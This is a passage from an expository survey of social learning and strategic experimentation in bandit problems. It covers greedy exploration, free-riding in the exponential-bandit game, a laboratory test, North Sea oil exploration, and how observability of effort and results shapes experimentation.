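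Short episodes can solve the problem when rewards are fixed. If choices are also free, and each agent makes two and keeps the better result, the first agent tries both arms and everyone learns which is better. But if rewards are randomly 0 or 1, learning fails with positive probability for every fixed number of choices m per agent. When it fails, agents abandon arm 2 after a limited number of trials, even though it is better by some margin. Bayesian regret again grows in proportion to the number of agents if the selection cost is small enough.

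To see why, suppose each agent makes five choices. Arm 2's average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its prior mean is 0.5, and arm 1's prior mean is higher. Suppose also that the first five trials of arm 2 all fail. Even four successes by a new agent would then raise arm 2's estimated average only to 5/11, which is still below 0.5. With positive probability, the estimate for arm 1 never falls far enough to make arm 2 look better.

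An agent that starts with arm 2 and switches to arm 1 later would do equally well on average by reversing the two choices, because the order of rewards does not affect the score. After starting with arm 1, it has no reason to move to arm 2, even with several choices left. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins turn this argument into a proof by working up from short episodes to longer ones.

The selection cost matters because, without it, indifferent agents can explore by accident. If choices were free, agents could not skip, and each wanted just one good picture, an agent whose first prompt succeeded would not care what it tried next. If it picked at random, it would sometimes try the neglected arm, and over many agents these trials would be enough for learning to succeed. Even a very small cost makes the agent stop after its first success, so the cost does not have to be large enough to deter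 someone who expects to gain from exploring.

The result also depends on full observability, which means that each new agent starts with exactly the information the previous agent had at the end. If arm 2 was not worth trying for the previous agent, it is not worth trying for the new one. Knowing the number of trials and the average reward of each arm is enough, so agents do not need to see every individual result. But people who use AI tools share only some of their experiences, and two users may have seen quite different reports. Nobody yet knows how partial observation changes the outcome, even when each agent makes only one choice.

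The minimum probability of failure that the theorem guarantees falls exponentially as episodes get longer. In the example, if arm 2 succeeds 80% of the time, the probability of five failures in a row is about 0.03%. Learning can also fail in other ways, and how the true probability of failure depends on m is an open question. The theorem is most informative for short episodes, such as a few prompts or purchases.

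### Diverse users as a substitute for exploration

These agents all want the same thing and face the same circumstances. When agents' circumstances differ, each can choose what looks best and still try something the others would not.

Suppose drivers choose among routes that differ in length, tolls and traffic lights. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features plus noise, and the weights are unknown but the same for everyone. This is a linear contextual bandit, where the context is the set of features that an agent sees before choosing. The features vary from trip to trip, so the drivers' selfish choices cover many combinations of them. If these are varied enough, drivers can learn all the weights from the results, and information about one route helps predict the reward of another.

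Much of the theory uses a smoothed model, described in *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020). An adversary may choose the features in each round, but each feature then receives independent Normal noise with standard deviation σ. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) studied greedy choice in this setting in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*. The resulting regret bounds are of order √T/σ, up to logarithmic factors. For any fixed σ, this matches the lone learner's worst-case rate of √T, but the bound worsens as σ shrinks and the contexts become less diverse.

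Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) improved on these results in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*. They showed that when contexts are diverse enough, the greedy algorithm almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate that any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. However, in the version where each arm has its own set of weights, Kannan and colleagues give the greedy algorithm some initial data, which they note can be seen as an exploration phase.

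### Diverse tastes and product reviews

Tastes can have a similar effect, but they also make reviews harder to interpret. *Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies customers who decide whether to buy one product of unknown quality. Each customer knows part of their taste before buying and discovers the rest afterwards. Their review depends on both quality and taste.

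Poor early reviews create a selection effect, because the only people who then buy the product are those who already have a strong liking for that kind of product, and they are easier to please. Suppose fans of a genre like 90% of its good books and 70% of its bad ones, while other readers like 60% and 30%. If only fans buy a bad book, 70% of its reviews are favourable, compared with 60% for a good book reviewed only by other readers.

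Customers who see the full history can correct for this. They can work out what each earlier customer knew, and therefore which kinds of people would have bought the product at that point. In the example, they would compare the 70% with the 90% that fans would give a good book. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, customers then learn the true quality and their uncertainty shrinks exponentially fast.

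If customers see only summary statistics, such as the share of favourable reviews, learning requires stronger assumptions. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, more information does not always speed up learning, because it also changes who buys, but a finer rating scale always does. These results assume sophisticated customers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who judge a product by its average review overestimate its quality.

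This model has only one product, so customers do not have to learn about a rival that nobody buys. *Balanced Social Learning* (Koh and Li, 2025) adds a second product. Each product's quality is worth either 0 or 1 to everyone, and each customer also gets a personal bonus from each product, between 0 and some maximum below 1. Everyone sees all the evidence from earlier purchases.

Without personal bonuses, customers could safely stop learning once they found a product worth 1, because nothing could be better. This is an exception to the earlier regret result, which assumed that arm 1 was unlikely to be perfect. If bonuses could exceed 1, each product would always have some buyers, and customers would eventually learn about both. If bonuses exist but cannot exceed 1, society may abandon a good product after an unlucky start, and the people who would have liked it most lose out. Koh and Li prove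 that no fixed type of evidence can rule this out, even with full transparency.

Slow learning can make these failures less likely. Suppose a low-quality product breaks down with a small probability p per purchase, and a high-quality product never does. Each purchase without a breakdown then raises confidence in the product only slightly. If both products are good and start with enough support, confidence in them can rise together while people with different tastes keep buying both. As p falls towards 0, the probability of an efficient outcome approaches 1 at least exponentially fast.

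When a single success can prove that a product is good, customers who see one rush to that product before they have learned about the other. In the one-product model, by contrast, faster learning is always better. Diverse tastes therefore do not guarantee enough exploration, and their effect depends on how much each new piece of evidence changes customers' opinions.

### A general test for when greedy choice works

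These successes have a common explanation. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies problems in which everyone knows a list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function gives an average reward for every arm. At each step, the greedy algorithm finds the function that best fits the results so far and plays the arm with the highest average reward under that function.

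Agents who played one inferior arm forever would eventually learn its average reward exactly. If knowing this average is enough to prove that some other arm is better, the inferior arm is self-identifiable. This is only partial identifiability, because agents need not be able to work out the whole reward function. Greedy regret grows more slowly than T for all initial data if and only if every inferior arm is self-identifiable.

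Learning succeeds, for example, when agents know that the averages of two arms sum to 1. Suppose arm 1 pays 0.6 on average and arm 2 pays 0.4. Agents who get stuck on arm 2 will eventually learn that it pays 0.4, infer that arm 1 pays 0.6, and switch without having explored on purpose. If they didn't know the sum, then for all they knew arm 1 might pay only 0.3, and they would have no reason to switch.

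Learning can also fail when rewards have a strong structure that agents know. Suppose agents set two switches up (+1) or down (−1), and the average reward is a weighted sum of the two positions. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the best choice is to set both up, which pays 0.75. Setting the first up and the second down pays 0.25. If the weights were instead 0.125 and −0.125, setting the first up and the second down would be the best choice and would also pay 0.25. Agents who believe these false weights therefore make that choice and get the average reward they expect, so they never find out that they are wrong.

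Slivkins and colleagues call such a false but self-confirming reward function a decoy. They prove that if a decoy exists and the greedy algorithm starts with one noisy result per arm, it has a positive probability of settling permanently on the decoy's best arm. Regret then grows in proportion to T. For linear problems without contexts, like the one with the switches, decoys exist for almost all weights.

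Contexts can remove the decoys if the features vary independently across arms and each arm's features vary in every direction. Any fixed way of choosing then produces enough information to determine all the weights. Even very small variations are enough in principle, although learning may be slow. But the variation has to cover every feature that matters. If only one arm has a certain feature, and agents wrongly believe that its weight is low, they will avoid that arm and never learn from the other arms' results that they are wrong.

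The structure of rewards matters as much as the diversity of contexts. If agents know only that similar arms have similar rewards in similar contexts, they learn little about one arm from the results of a distant one. Decoys then exist for almost all problems, however diverse the contexts.

Problems that pass the test are easy for other algorithms too, so the greedy algorithm's success on them is not special. Slivkins and colleagues show that regret grows more slowly than T for any algorithm that stops playing an arm once it has determined the arm's average reward and established that the arm is inferior.

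The criterion is exact for finite lists of reward functions, but it separates success from failure only in the long run. The guaranteed probability of getting stuck can be extremely small, and the regret bound for successful cases can have a very large constant. The greedy algorithm may therefore do well for a long time on a problem that fails the criterion, or badly on one that meets it. Slivkins and colleagues report that in large-scale experiments by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2021), exploration was clearly needed in some settings, but the greedy algorithm performed well without it in others.

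## Free-riding and encouragement among long-lived experimenters

An oil company that will drill in the same region for decades has a reason to pay for exploration, because it will use much of what it learns. But if it can also see the results of other companies' wells, it may explore less and let the others supply the information, which economists call free-riding. The firms in Chamley and Gale's model also waited for one another, but they already had private information, whereas here one of the companies has to pay to produce it.

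In 1999, Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris modeled this conflict as a game in which several players face copies of the same two-armed bandit. Rewards arrive as a continuous noisy flow, which makes the game hard to solve. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, kept the structure but replaced the noise with rare and unmistakable successes, producing a version with exact solutions.

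### The exponential-bandit game

Each of N players continuously divides its time between a safe arm, which pays s per unit of time, and a risky arm, which is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A bad risky arm never pays, while a good one pays lump sums, called breakthroughs, at random moments. A player who uses a good risky arm full-time gets breakthroughs at an average rate of λ and earns an average of g per unit of time, which is more than s. Players discount future rewards at rate r. They see all actions and results, so they share a belief p, the probability that the risky arm is good. Experimentation means using the risky arm before anyone knows its quality.

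A single breakthrough proves that the arm is good, and everyone then uses it for ever. Until that happens, the belief can only fall. Let K be the number of players experimenting, with part-time use counted as a fraction. In a short interval dt, a good arm fails to produce a breakthrough with probability 1 − Kλ dt, and a bad arm always fails. Bayes' rule then gives

dp = −Kλp(1 − p) dt.

In terms of odds, after a total of A units of experimentation without a breakthrough,

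p/(1 − p) = [p_0/(1 − p_0)] · e^(−λA).

The factor e^(−λA) is also the probability that a good arm would have produced nothing so far. If players start at belief p_0 and give up at a lower belief, their chance of missing a good arm is therefore the final odds divided by the starting odds. The number of players and how fast they work do not affect this chance.

With s = 1, g = 2, r = λ and a prior of 1/2, the odds that the arm is good start at 1. If players give up at a belief of 1/3, the odds have fallen to 1/2, so they miss a good arm half the time. Persisting until the belief reaches 1/6, where the odds are 1/5, reduces this to 20%.

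### When a planner would give up

Suppose a planner directs all N players and considers having them experiment for one more moment, dt, before giving up. Each player would forgo s − gp per unit of time, so the cost is N(s − gp) dt. The chance of a breakthrough is Nλp dt. It would raise every player's reward from s to g for ever, which is worth N(g − s)/r today. The cost equals the expected gain when

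s − gp = Nλp(g − s)/r,

and solving for p gives the planner's stopping belief,

p*_N = rs / (rg + Nλ(g − s)).

In the example, a lone player stops experimenting when p falls to 1/3, and a planner for four players stops at 1/6. Continuing is worth more in a larger group because more players benefit from a breakthrough. A myopic player would stop once p fell below s/g, which is 1/2 here, so any experimentation below the prior is done for the sake of information.

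### What a self-interested player compares

To work out what players do without a planner, we need the value u(p) that a player expects at each belief p. Keller and colleagues measure this value as the total discounted reward multiplied by r, so receiving s forever has value s. Let k be the share of time the player spends on the risky arm, and K_o the amount of experimentation by the other players.

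Over a short interval, the player earns s − k(s − gp) per unit of time. With probability (k + K_o)λp dt somebody has a breakthrough, and the player's value jumps from u to g. Otherwise the belief falls, and the value falls with it by (k + K_o)λp(1 − p)u′(p) dt, where u′ is the slope of u. Adding these effects and allowing for discounting gives the value equation:

u(p) = s + K_o · b(p) + max k · [b(p) − c(p)], with k between 0 and 1,

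where

c(p) = s − gp,

b(p) = (λp/r) · [g − u(p) − (1 − p)u′(p)].

Here c is the immediate reward a player loses by experimenting full-time, and b is what one player gains from the information that a full-time experimenter produces. A player receives K_o · b from the others whatever it does, so it experiments only if b exceeds c. A planner would have it experiment whenever b exceeds c/N, because all N players gain b and only the experimenter loses c.

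The difference between c and c/N is the information externality in this game. Keller and colleagues use it to prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium is inefficient. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies and depends only on the current shared belief. If players followed the planner's policy, b would approach c/N as the belief neared the planner's stopping point, so each player would gain by switching to the safe arm earlier.

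### Four players who give up as early as one

The game has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. In the example with four players, everyone experiments full-time while the belief is above about 0.48, and nobody experiments below 1/3. Between these beliefs, the players cannot all experiment full-time, because each would rather free-ride. They cannot all use the safe arm either, because each would then want to experiment, as a lone player would. So each divides its time between the arms in a way that leaves the others indifferent between them.

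Indifference means that b = c, and substituting this into the value equation gives each player's share of time on the risky arm:

k(p) = [u(p) − s] / [(N − 1)(s − gp)].

The condition b = c does not contain N, so a player's value at these beliefs is the same in a group of any size. At a belief of 0.4, a lone player's value is 1.025, and a member of any larger group has a value of 1.027. Almost all the potential benefit of having other players disappears because they experiment less. A lone player would experiment full-time at this belief, but two players together experiment only 27% as much, four players 18%, and a very large group about 14%.

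Experimentation ends at a belief of 1/3 for any number of players. Suppose the others have stopped at 1/3 and one player considers continuing. The others will resume only after a breakthrough, when nobody has anything left to learn. This player therefore gains nothing from their experiments and faces the same choice as a lone player, who would stop.

| Starting from a belief of 1/2 | Experimentation ends at | Chance of finding a good arm | Value per player |
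|---|---|---|---|
| Lone player | 1/3 | 50% | 1.125 |
| Four players in symmetric equilibrium | 1/3 | 50% | 1.152 |
| Four players directed by a planner | 1/6 | 80% | 1.267 |

Four players thus find a good arm no more often than one does, and they get only about a fifth of the gain a planner could give them. They gain this much because they share the cost and learn quickly while the belief is above 0.48. But effort falls so fast near 1/3 that the belief approaches this level without reaching it, whereas a lone player's belief reaches it in finite time.

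### Taking turns

Players who use one arm at a time can do better, but not by each choosing a belief at which to stop for good. With two players in the example, suppose player 2 expects player 1 to experiment until the belief falls to 1/3. Player 2's best reply is to stop at about 0.436 and free-ride from there. Player 1 then does better to rest between beliefs of about 0.458 and 0.436, because player 2 is experimenting anyway. When the belief reaches 0.436 and player 2 stops, nobody will learn anything more unless player 1 resumes, so player 1 experiments alone until the belief falls to 1/3.

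Player 1 therefore experiments, rests and experiments again. Given this plan, player 2 has no reason to change its own. It cannot leave the experimenting between beliefs of 0.458 and 0.436 to player 1, because player 1 will not resume until the belief has fallen to 0.436, and the belief will not fall unless somebody experiments. The two plans form an equilibrium. Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium has every player using a single cut-off, so at least one player must switch back and forth in this way.

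They also show that players can swap roles more often. The table gives the values for two players who start from a belief of 1/2.

| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 1.147 | 1.147 | 1.147 |
| One swap, as above | 1.143 | 1.190 | 1.167 |
| Very frequent swaps | 1.168 | 1.168 | 1.168 |
| Planner | 1.192 | 1.192 | 1.192 |

Even the most unequal form of turn-taking gives a higher average payoff than the symmetric equilibrium, though player 1 does slightly worse. If the players swap often, both do better. The improvement comes entirely from speed. Because one player is always experimenting, the belief reaches 1/3 in finite time, but the players still stop there and miss half of all good arms. With a finite number of swaps, somebody must take the last turn, and that player has no reason to experiment beyond the point where a lone player would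 stop.

The same pattern appears when players differ in ability. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) study two players with different technologies for exploring the risky arm. All Markov perfect equilibria of their game involve the same amount of experimentation, but the expected speed of learning differs between them.

If players can take turns experimenting infinitely often, nobody has a last turn. Keller and colleagues construct equilibria in which the turns become shorter and shorter, and the belief at which experimentation ends can be arbitrarily close to the planner's. Four players could then find a good arm almost 80% of the time. Players are willing to take their turns because each gives up little compared with the gain from the others' later turns, and if a player skips a turn, the belief doesn't fall to the level at which the next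 player would start. But late in the process only one player experiments at a time, while a planner would have all four experimenting.

These equilibria need players who can react instantly. Keller and Rady (2015) note in *Breakdowns* that the equilibria with infinitely many swaps are not limits of equilibria in games where players act at separate moments, however close together. The case for ordinary turn-taking is stronger. Players can also improve on the symmetric outcome by responding to one another's past behaviour instead of only to the current belief.

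### When company encourages experimentation

In Bolton and Harris's game, the presence of others also gives a player a reason to experiment more, known as the encouragement effect. If a player continues after the others have stopped, good results may make the others optimistic enough to resume, and their experiments then give the first player more information. This can keep players experimenting when their beliefs are so pessimistic that a lone player would stop.

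*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), an earlier paper by Keller and Rady, sets out two conditions that the encouragement effect requires. A player's experiments must make the others more likely to experiment later, and those later experiments must be valuable to that player. The exponential game fails the second condition because a breakthrough shows that the arm is good, leaving nothing to learn. If bad arms also produce occasional breakthroughs, one success leads the others to resume experimenting while there is still something to learn. Keller and Rady found that encouragement then occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium.

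The noisy rewards in Bolton and Harris's game also meet both conditions. The rewards follow Brownian motion, a random path that moves up and down continuously, so good news arrives in small pieces and is never conclusive. But encouragement does not overcome free-riding in this game. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) cites Bolton and Harris's result that when the risky arm currently looks worse than the safe one, each player's experimentation falls towards zero as the group grows.

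In Li's model, players extend a line of technologies, each related to the one before, rather than testing one fixed arm. Anyone can use the best technology found so far, and each success makes possible further research that may lead to something better. In the symmetric equilibrium, encouragement outweighs free-riding in large groups if and only if players are patient enough and the technologies offer increasing returns to cooperation. The earlier pessimistic results therefore depend partly on assuming a fixed amount to discover.

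### When news is bad

People learn about some technologies from failures instead of successes. Keller and Rady give the example of lithium-ion batteries in aircraft. After reports of fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350. In *Breakdowns*, players minimise costs. The safe machine has a known running cost. The risky machine costs nothing to run, but if it is bad, it breaks down at random times, and each breakdown has a large cost. In the simplest case, a good machine never breaks down, so a single breakdown proves that the machine is bad.

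This reverses the way beliefs move. Players become more optimistic as long as no breakdown occurs, so once they have started at full speed, they continue until one does. The main danger is that they never start, or start too slowly.

Keller and Rady illustrate this with a safe machine that costs 2 per unit of time and a risky one that, if bad, breaks down at rate 1. Each breakdown costs 8, and the discount rate is 1. A lone player who tries a bad machine pays 8 at the first breakdown, then switches to the safe machine and pays 2 per unit of time. Because the breakdown comes later, discounting halves these costs to (8 + 2)/2 = 5. If q is the probability that the machine is bad, trying it has an expected cost of 5q, compared with 2 for the safe machine. The lone player therefore tries it if q is below 0.4, that is, if the machine is good with probability above 0.6.

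With two players, the first breakdown on a bad machine comes sooner, so discounting reduces its cost by only a third. But only one of them pays the 8, so the average cost per player is (8/2 + 2) × 2/3 = 4. A planner would therefore have them start if the machine is good with probability above 0.5.

| Probability that the machine is good | Planner | Two players in symmetric equilibrium | Lone player |
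|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | no trial | no trial | no trial |
| 0.50 to 0.54 | full use | no trial | no trial |
| 0.54 to 0.60 | full use | part-time use | no trial |
| 0.60 to 0.67 | full use | part-time use | full use |
| above 0.67 | full use | full use | full use |

Between 0.54 and 0.60, each player experiments only because the other is there. A period without a breakdown is good news but not proof, so it makes the other player more willing to experiment and still leaves something to learn. Between 0.60 and 0.67, free-riding has the stronger effect, and both players hold back from experimenting, though either would experiment alone.

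Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, show how free-riding and encouragement arise near the same belief. Suppose everyone else follows the lone player's rule and starts experimenting at a belief of 0.60. Just above 0.60, a player can learn from the others without experimenting, so it uses the safe arm. Just below 0.60, the others will start only if this player raises the belief, so it experiments. At much lower beliefs, it returns to the safe arm. Its best reply therefore switches from safe to risky, back to safe and then to risky again as the belief rises.

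Turn-taking helps less reliably here than with breakthroughs. Keller and Rady show that just below the belief at which everyone uses the risky machine full-time, the symmetric equilibrium does better than any equilibrium in which players take turns using it. When players are more pessimistic, turn-taking can do better because it may allow experimentation to start earlier.

Free-riders can also end up worse off than the player who experiments first. In the most unequal two-player equilibrium, one player tries the machine first while the other watches. If there is no breakdown, the second player has to take over, and the expected loss from doing so cancels the benefit of having watched.

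In the symmetric equilibrium, players with fairly pessimistic beliefs would turn down a small amount of free information about the machine. The information would help each of them choose, but it would also change how much the others experiment, and the harm from that change would outweigh the benefit.

### A laboratory test

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had 100 people in Sydney play the exponential game in groups of two or three. Subjects could switch between the safe and risky arms at any time. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. The risky arm was good with probability 1/2, and a good one paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 points a second on average. Each game ended at a random moment, after 120 seconds on average, which has the same effect as discounting. Under these rules, a lone player should stop using the risky arm once their belief that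 it is good falls to 0.23.

In half of the groups, all members had a risky arm of the same quality, and everyone knew this. In the control groups, each member's arm was good or bad independently of the others'. All subjects saw what the other members of their group did and earned, but only those outside the control groups could learn about their own arm from it. Each group played six games, with the same pre-drawn random events in both treatments.

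Before a breakthrough, subjects with a common arm spent 59% of their time on it in pairs and 54% in groups of three, compared with 82% and 84% in the control groups. This difference alone is not evidence of free-riding. When several people test the same arm without success, their belief that the arm is good falls faster, so even a player who never free-rode would stop earlier.

Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared subjects at the same beliefs. They used beliefs between 0.23 and 0.34 for pairs, and between 0.23 and 0.36 for groups of three. In these ranges, a lone player should always experiment, but at least one player free-rides in every Markov perfect equilibrium.

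| | Pairs, common arm | Pairs, control | Threes, common arm | Threes, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on risky arm in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time on risky arm at optimistic beliefs | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Subjects' games that followed a cut-off rule | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one experimenter | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |

The first row fits the theory well. The second does not, because at optimistic beliefs every player should use the risky arm whatever the others do. Subjects may have free-rode too early because they could not calculate the exact belief at which free-riding became worthwhile. If so, the treatment should make a larger difference in the free-riding range than at optimistic beliefs. Hoelzemann and Klein found this in pairs (p = 0.04) but not in groups of three (p = 0.51), so the evidence that people free-rode for strategic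 reasons is stronger for pairs.

The last two rows suggest turn-taking. They count against another equilibrium, in which everyone conditions on past behaviour and experiments together until 0.23, because subjects in that equilibrium would have followed cut-off rules as often as the control groups did. However, subjects with a common arm also had more information to follow, which may explain some of their switching.

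At beliefs below 0.23, where nobody should experiment, pairs with a common arm still spent about half of their time on the risky arm. Control subjects spent more time on it, so there was no sign of encouragement, which is what the theory predicts when good news is conclusive. But this evidence comes from only two of the six games, because the others ended too early.

Subjects benefited from one another's results. Those in pairs with a common arm earned an average of 1,236 points a game, compared with 1,031 in the control group, and those in groups of three earned 1,420, compared with 981. The difference for pairs was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). We cannot tell from earnings which equilibrium subjects were playing, because the predicted differences between equilibria are only about 10 to 15 points, while chance moved a group's average by around 1,000.

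### Exploration for oil in the North Sea

Oil exploration has the main features of the game. A well costs millions of dollars, its result gives information about nearby areas, and different companies often hold the neighbouring licences. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) used the record of every exploration well drilled in the main British oil region from 1964 to 1990 to estimate how much free-riding cost.

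The British government divided the sea into blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and licensed them to companies. About one exploration well in five found oil, and the chances of success in neighbouring blocks had a correlation of 0.47. A rival's well in a neighbouring block was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than a rival's experiment in a game where all arms are identical. Licences usually required at most one well per block, while companies drilled about ten before deciding to develop a field, so they could delay much of their drilling.

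Companies could keep their results confidential for about five years, although news leaked through shared staff, contractors and partners. There is no record of which results each company knew, so Hodgson inferred this from how strongly companies reacted to rivals' wells compared with their own. They behaved as if they saw 64% of rivals' results before publication. They were also less likely to drill when more nearby wells had results they had not yet seen, as one would expect if they were waiting for those results.

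Hodgson then simulated how the industry would have developed if companies had not expected to learn anything more from rivals. They could still use results they had already seen, but had no reason to wait for more. Exploration happened about a year and a half earlier. The number of wells rose by only 8%, but developed blocks increased from 34 to 56, because companies learned sooner and delayed development less. The industry's surplus, which is oil revenue minus costs, rose by 52%, from $42 billion to $65 billion in 2015 prices. When Hodgson simulated a single company holding all the licences, the surplus was $82 billion.

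These figures depend heavily on the model. The companies in the first simulation hold false beliefs, since their rivals do keep drilling, so the simulation measures how strong the incentive to wait is, not an outcome that any policy could produce. In a 2019 version of the study, Hodgson estimated a smaller gain of 31% and a shift of about one year.

Sharing more information makes exploration more efficient, but it also encourages companies to wait for others to drill. In Hodgson's simulations, letting companies see all of one another's results raised surplus by 24% when their drilling behaviour stayed the same, because they wasted fewer wells on areas that others knew to be poor. When companies could also respond by waiting more, the gain disappeared, and surplus fell slightly below its original level. Yet in separate simulations of the confidentiality rule, publishing results immediately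 raised surplus by 28%. Lengthening the confidentiality period to 7.5 years also raised surplus relative to the actual rule, because it gave companies less reason to wait. The estimates therefore support the claim that free-riding reduced surplus more strongly than they support any particular confidentiality period.

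## What experimenters can see, hide and tell one another

North Sea oil companies saw some of their rivals' results, whereas players in the exponential game see everything. Those players also ignore who did what in the past, because their Markov strategies depend only on the current belief. Changing either assumption can raise experimentation to the planner's level, and in some cases above it.

### Threatening to stop

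If players can respond to past behaviour, they could all experiment until the belief falls to the planner's stopping point, and all stop immediately if anyone switches to the safe arm early. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) shows when this threat is credible in a model where players act in separate rounds, as the rounds become very short.

In the notation used earlier, a player whose choice affects only its own experiments compares b with c. If refusing to experiment would end everyone's experiments, the player would lose N·b, so it continues as long as b exceeds c/N, as a planner would want.

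The critical moment comes just before the planner would stop experimenting. At such pessimistic beliefs, a lone player would already have given up, so each player wants to use the safe arm if the others do. The threat to stop experimenting if anyone shirks is therefore credible as long as beliefs stay in this range. With Brownian rewards they do, because beliefs move only slightly in a short round. A player who shirks loses the benefit of all the experiments, even if the others' latest results were encouraging. Full efficiency is then possible, although no Markov perfect equilibrium achieves it.

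The threat does not work when a breakthrough is conclusive. Suppose a player shirks in the last planned round. If another player has a breakthrough, the shirker will use the good arm for ever and nobody can stop it. If nobody has one, everyone was about to stop anyway. The shirker therefore loses only the information from its own experiment, as it would if it were alone. When successes are informative but not conclusive, players can use the threat to achieve part of the planner's gain, and when each success moves the belief only a little, they can achieve all of it.

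Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, showed that when news is conclusive and public, players in equilibrium stop experimenting at the same belief as a lone player would, even if a mediator helps them coordinate.

The threat still makes experimentation faster. In the earlier example with four players and a starting belief of 1/2, everyone can experiment full-time until the belief reaches 1/3. If the arm is good, they discover this only half the time, but each player's value is 1.210, compared with 1.152 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium and 1.267 under a planner.

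These equilibria are strongly symmetric, meaning that after any history all players follow the same strategy, even one who has just deviated. When one player shirks, the whole group therefore bears the punishment until it returns to the better strategy at a random time. Hörner and colleagues prove that more complicated equilibria cannot raise the highest average payoff or lower the lowest, which is what a lone player would get.

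The results hold only when rounds are short, and the proof does not cover the breakdowns model. People may also fail to coordinate on such a strategy, as seems to have happened with the subjects in Sydney.

### Patience without punishment

Patience alone does not remove free-riding. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) keeps Markov strategies but removes discounting. Each player minimises its total expected payoff shortfall relative to a player who knows the risky arm's quality. To keep this total finite, the model adds a small flow of free information, as much as a player would produce by spending a share k_0 of its time on the risky arm.

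Let m be the risky arm's expected reward at the current belief, and f the expected reward of an informed player. A player on the safe arm falls behind by f − s per unit of time. In the equation for the total shortfall, this loss must balance the value of what the player learns meanwhile, (k_0 + K_o) · b, where K_o is the others' experimentation. The player is indifferent between the arms when b equals the cost of experimenting, s − m. Substituting this and setting K_o = (N − 1)k gives the symmetric equilibrium when m is below s:

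k = [(f − s)/(s − m) − k_0] / (N − 1),

cut off at 0 and 1. The formula holds whether news arrives continuously, in jumps or both, and for any finite number of possible qualities.

With s = 1, g = 2 and a belief of 0.4, the ratio in the formula is 0.4/0.2 = 2. If k_0 is negligible, each of four players spends two thirds of its time on the risky arm, and each of 11 players spends one fifth. A planner would have them all experiment full-time. The encouragement effect is absent because a player's best reply depends on how much the others experiment now, not on what they might do later.

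### Hiding effort

Colleagues who work in different places may see one another's results but not how hard anyone tried. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies a team in which each member pays for its own effort and a single breakthrough completes the project for everybody. Members therefore benefit directly from a colleague's success, as well as from the information.

Hiding effort makes people work harder in this setting. Suppose two colleagues think a project has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, a month of full-time work by both would complete it with 50% probability. After a month without success, they would lower their belief that it is feasible to 33%. But if one of them visibly did nothing, the lack of success would be weaker evidence against the project, and their belief would fall only to 41%. The other colleague would then be more willing to work the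 next month, which benefits the one who shirked. If effort is hidden, the other colleague assumes that both worked, so shirking doesn't bring this benefit.

Team members still free-ride. Bonatti and Hörner found that they work too little and put off effort, and that larger teams take longer to succeed. Members' effort declines over time but doesn't stop until the project succeeds. Deadlines help, but better monitoring may not.

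With bad news the effect of visibility reverses, and visible effort reduces free-riding, as Hörner and Skrzypacz explain in their account of a later model by Bonatti and Hörner. Suppose the colleagues are instead testing a machine that may break down. If both use it for a month without a breakdown, their belief that it is good might rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If one visibly left it idle, the belief would rise only to 0.59. The other colleague would then be less willing to continue, which punishes the shirker.

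The kind of news also affects whether someone who shirks in secret will continue. On the project, the shirker is more optimistic than the colleague, at 0.41 instead of 1/3, which is a reason to return to work. With the machine, the shirker has a reason to keep shirking, being more pessimistic than the colleague, at 0.59 instead of 2/3. Because small deviations can grow in this way, players in the bad-news equilibrium choose at random when to start using the machine, instead of dividing their time between the arms.

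### Hiding results

A diner can often see that a neighbour keeps returning to a restaurant, but not how good the meals were. Unlike agents in the herding models, the diner can also learn by eating there, and both the diner and the neighbour may go on choosing restaurants for years.

Vieille, Rosenberg and Solan (2007), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, simplified the problem by assuming that a player who stops experimenting can never resume, and proved that both players use cut-offs in every equilibrium. While the other player continues, each compares the belief based on its own results with a threshold that never rises, because the other's persistence is a good sign. If the other stops, the remaining player takes this into account and then decides alone.

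When exit is irreversible, nobody can stop, watch the others and come back, which removes an important form of free-riding. Hörner and Skrzypacz note that the planner's outcome is then an equilibrium if results are public. When results are private and there are many players, one exit can persuade others with similar beliefs to leave immediately. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Murto and Välimäki in which exits come in waves separated by quiet periods and, on the whole, come too late.

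*Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) lets players return to the risky arm after leaving it. Two players take turns choosing. They see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs, and they cannot talk. A player who has had a success knows that the risky arm is good and uses it for ever. A player who keeps using it may therefore have had a success, or may only be experimenting.

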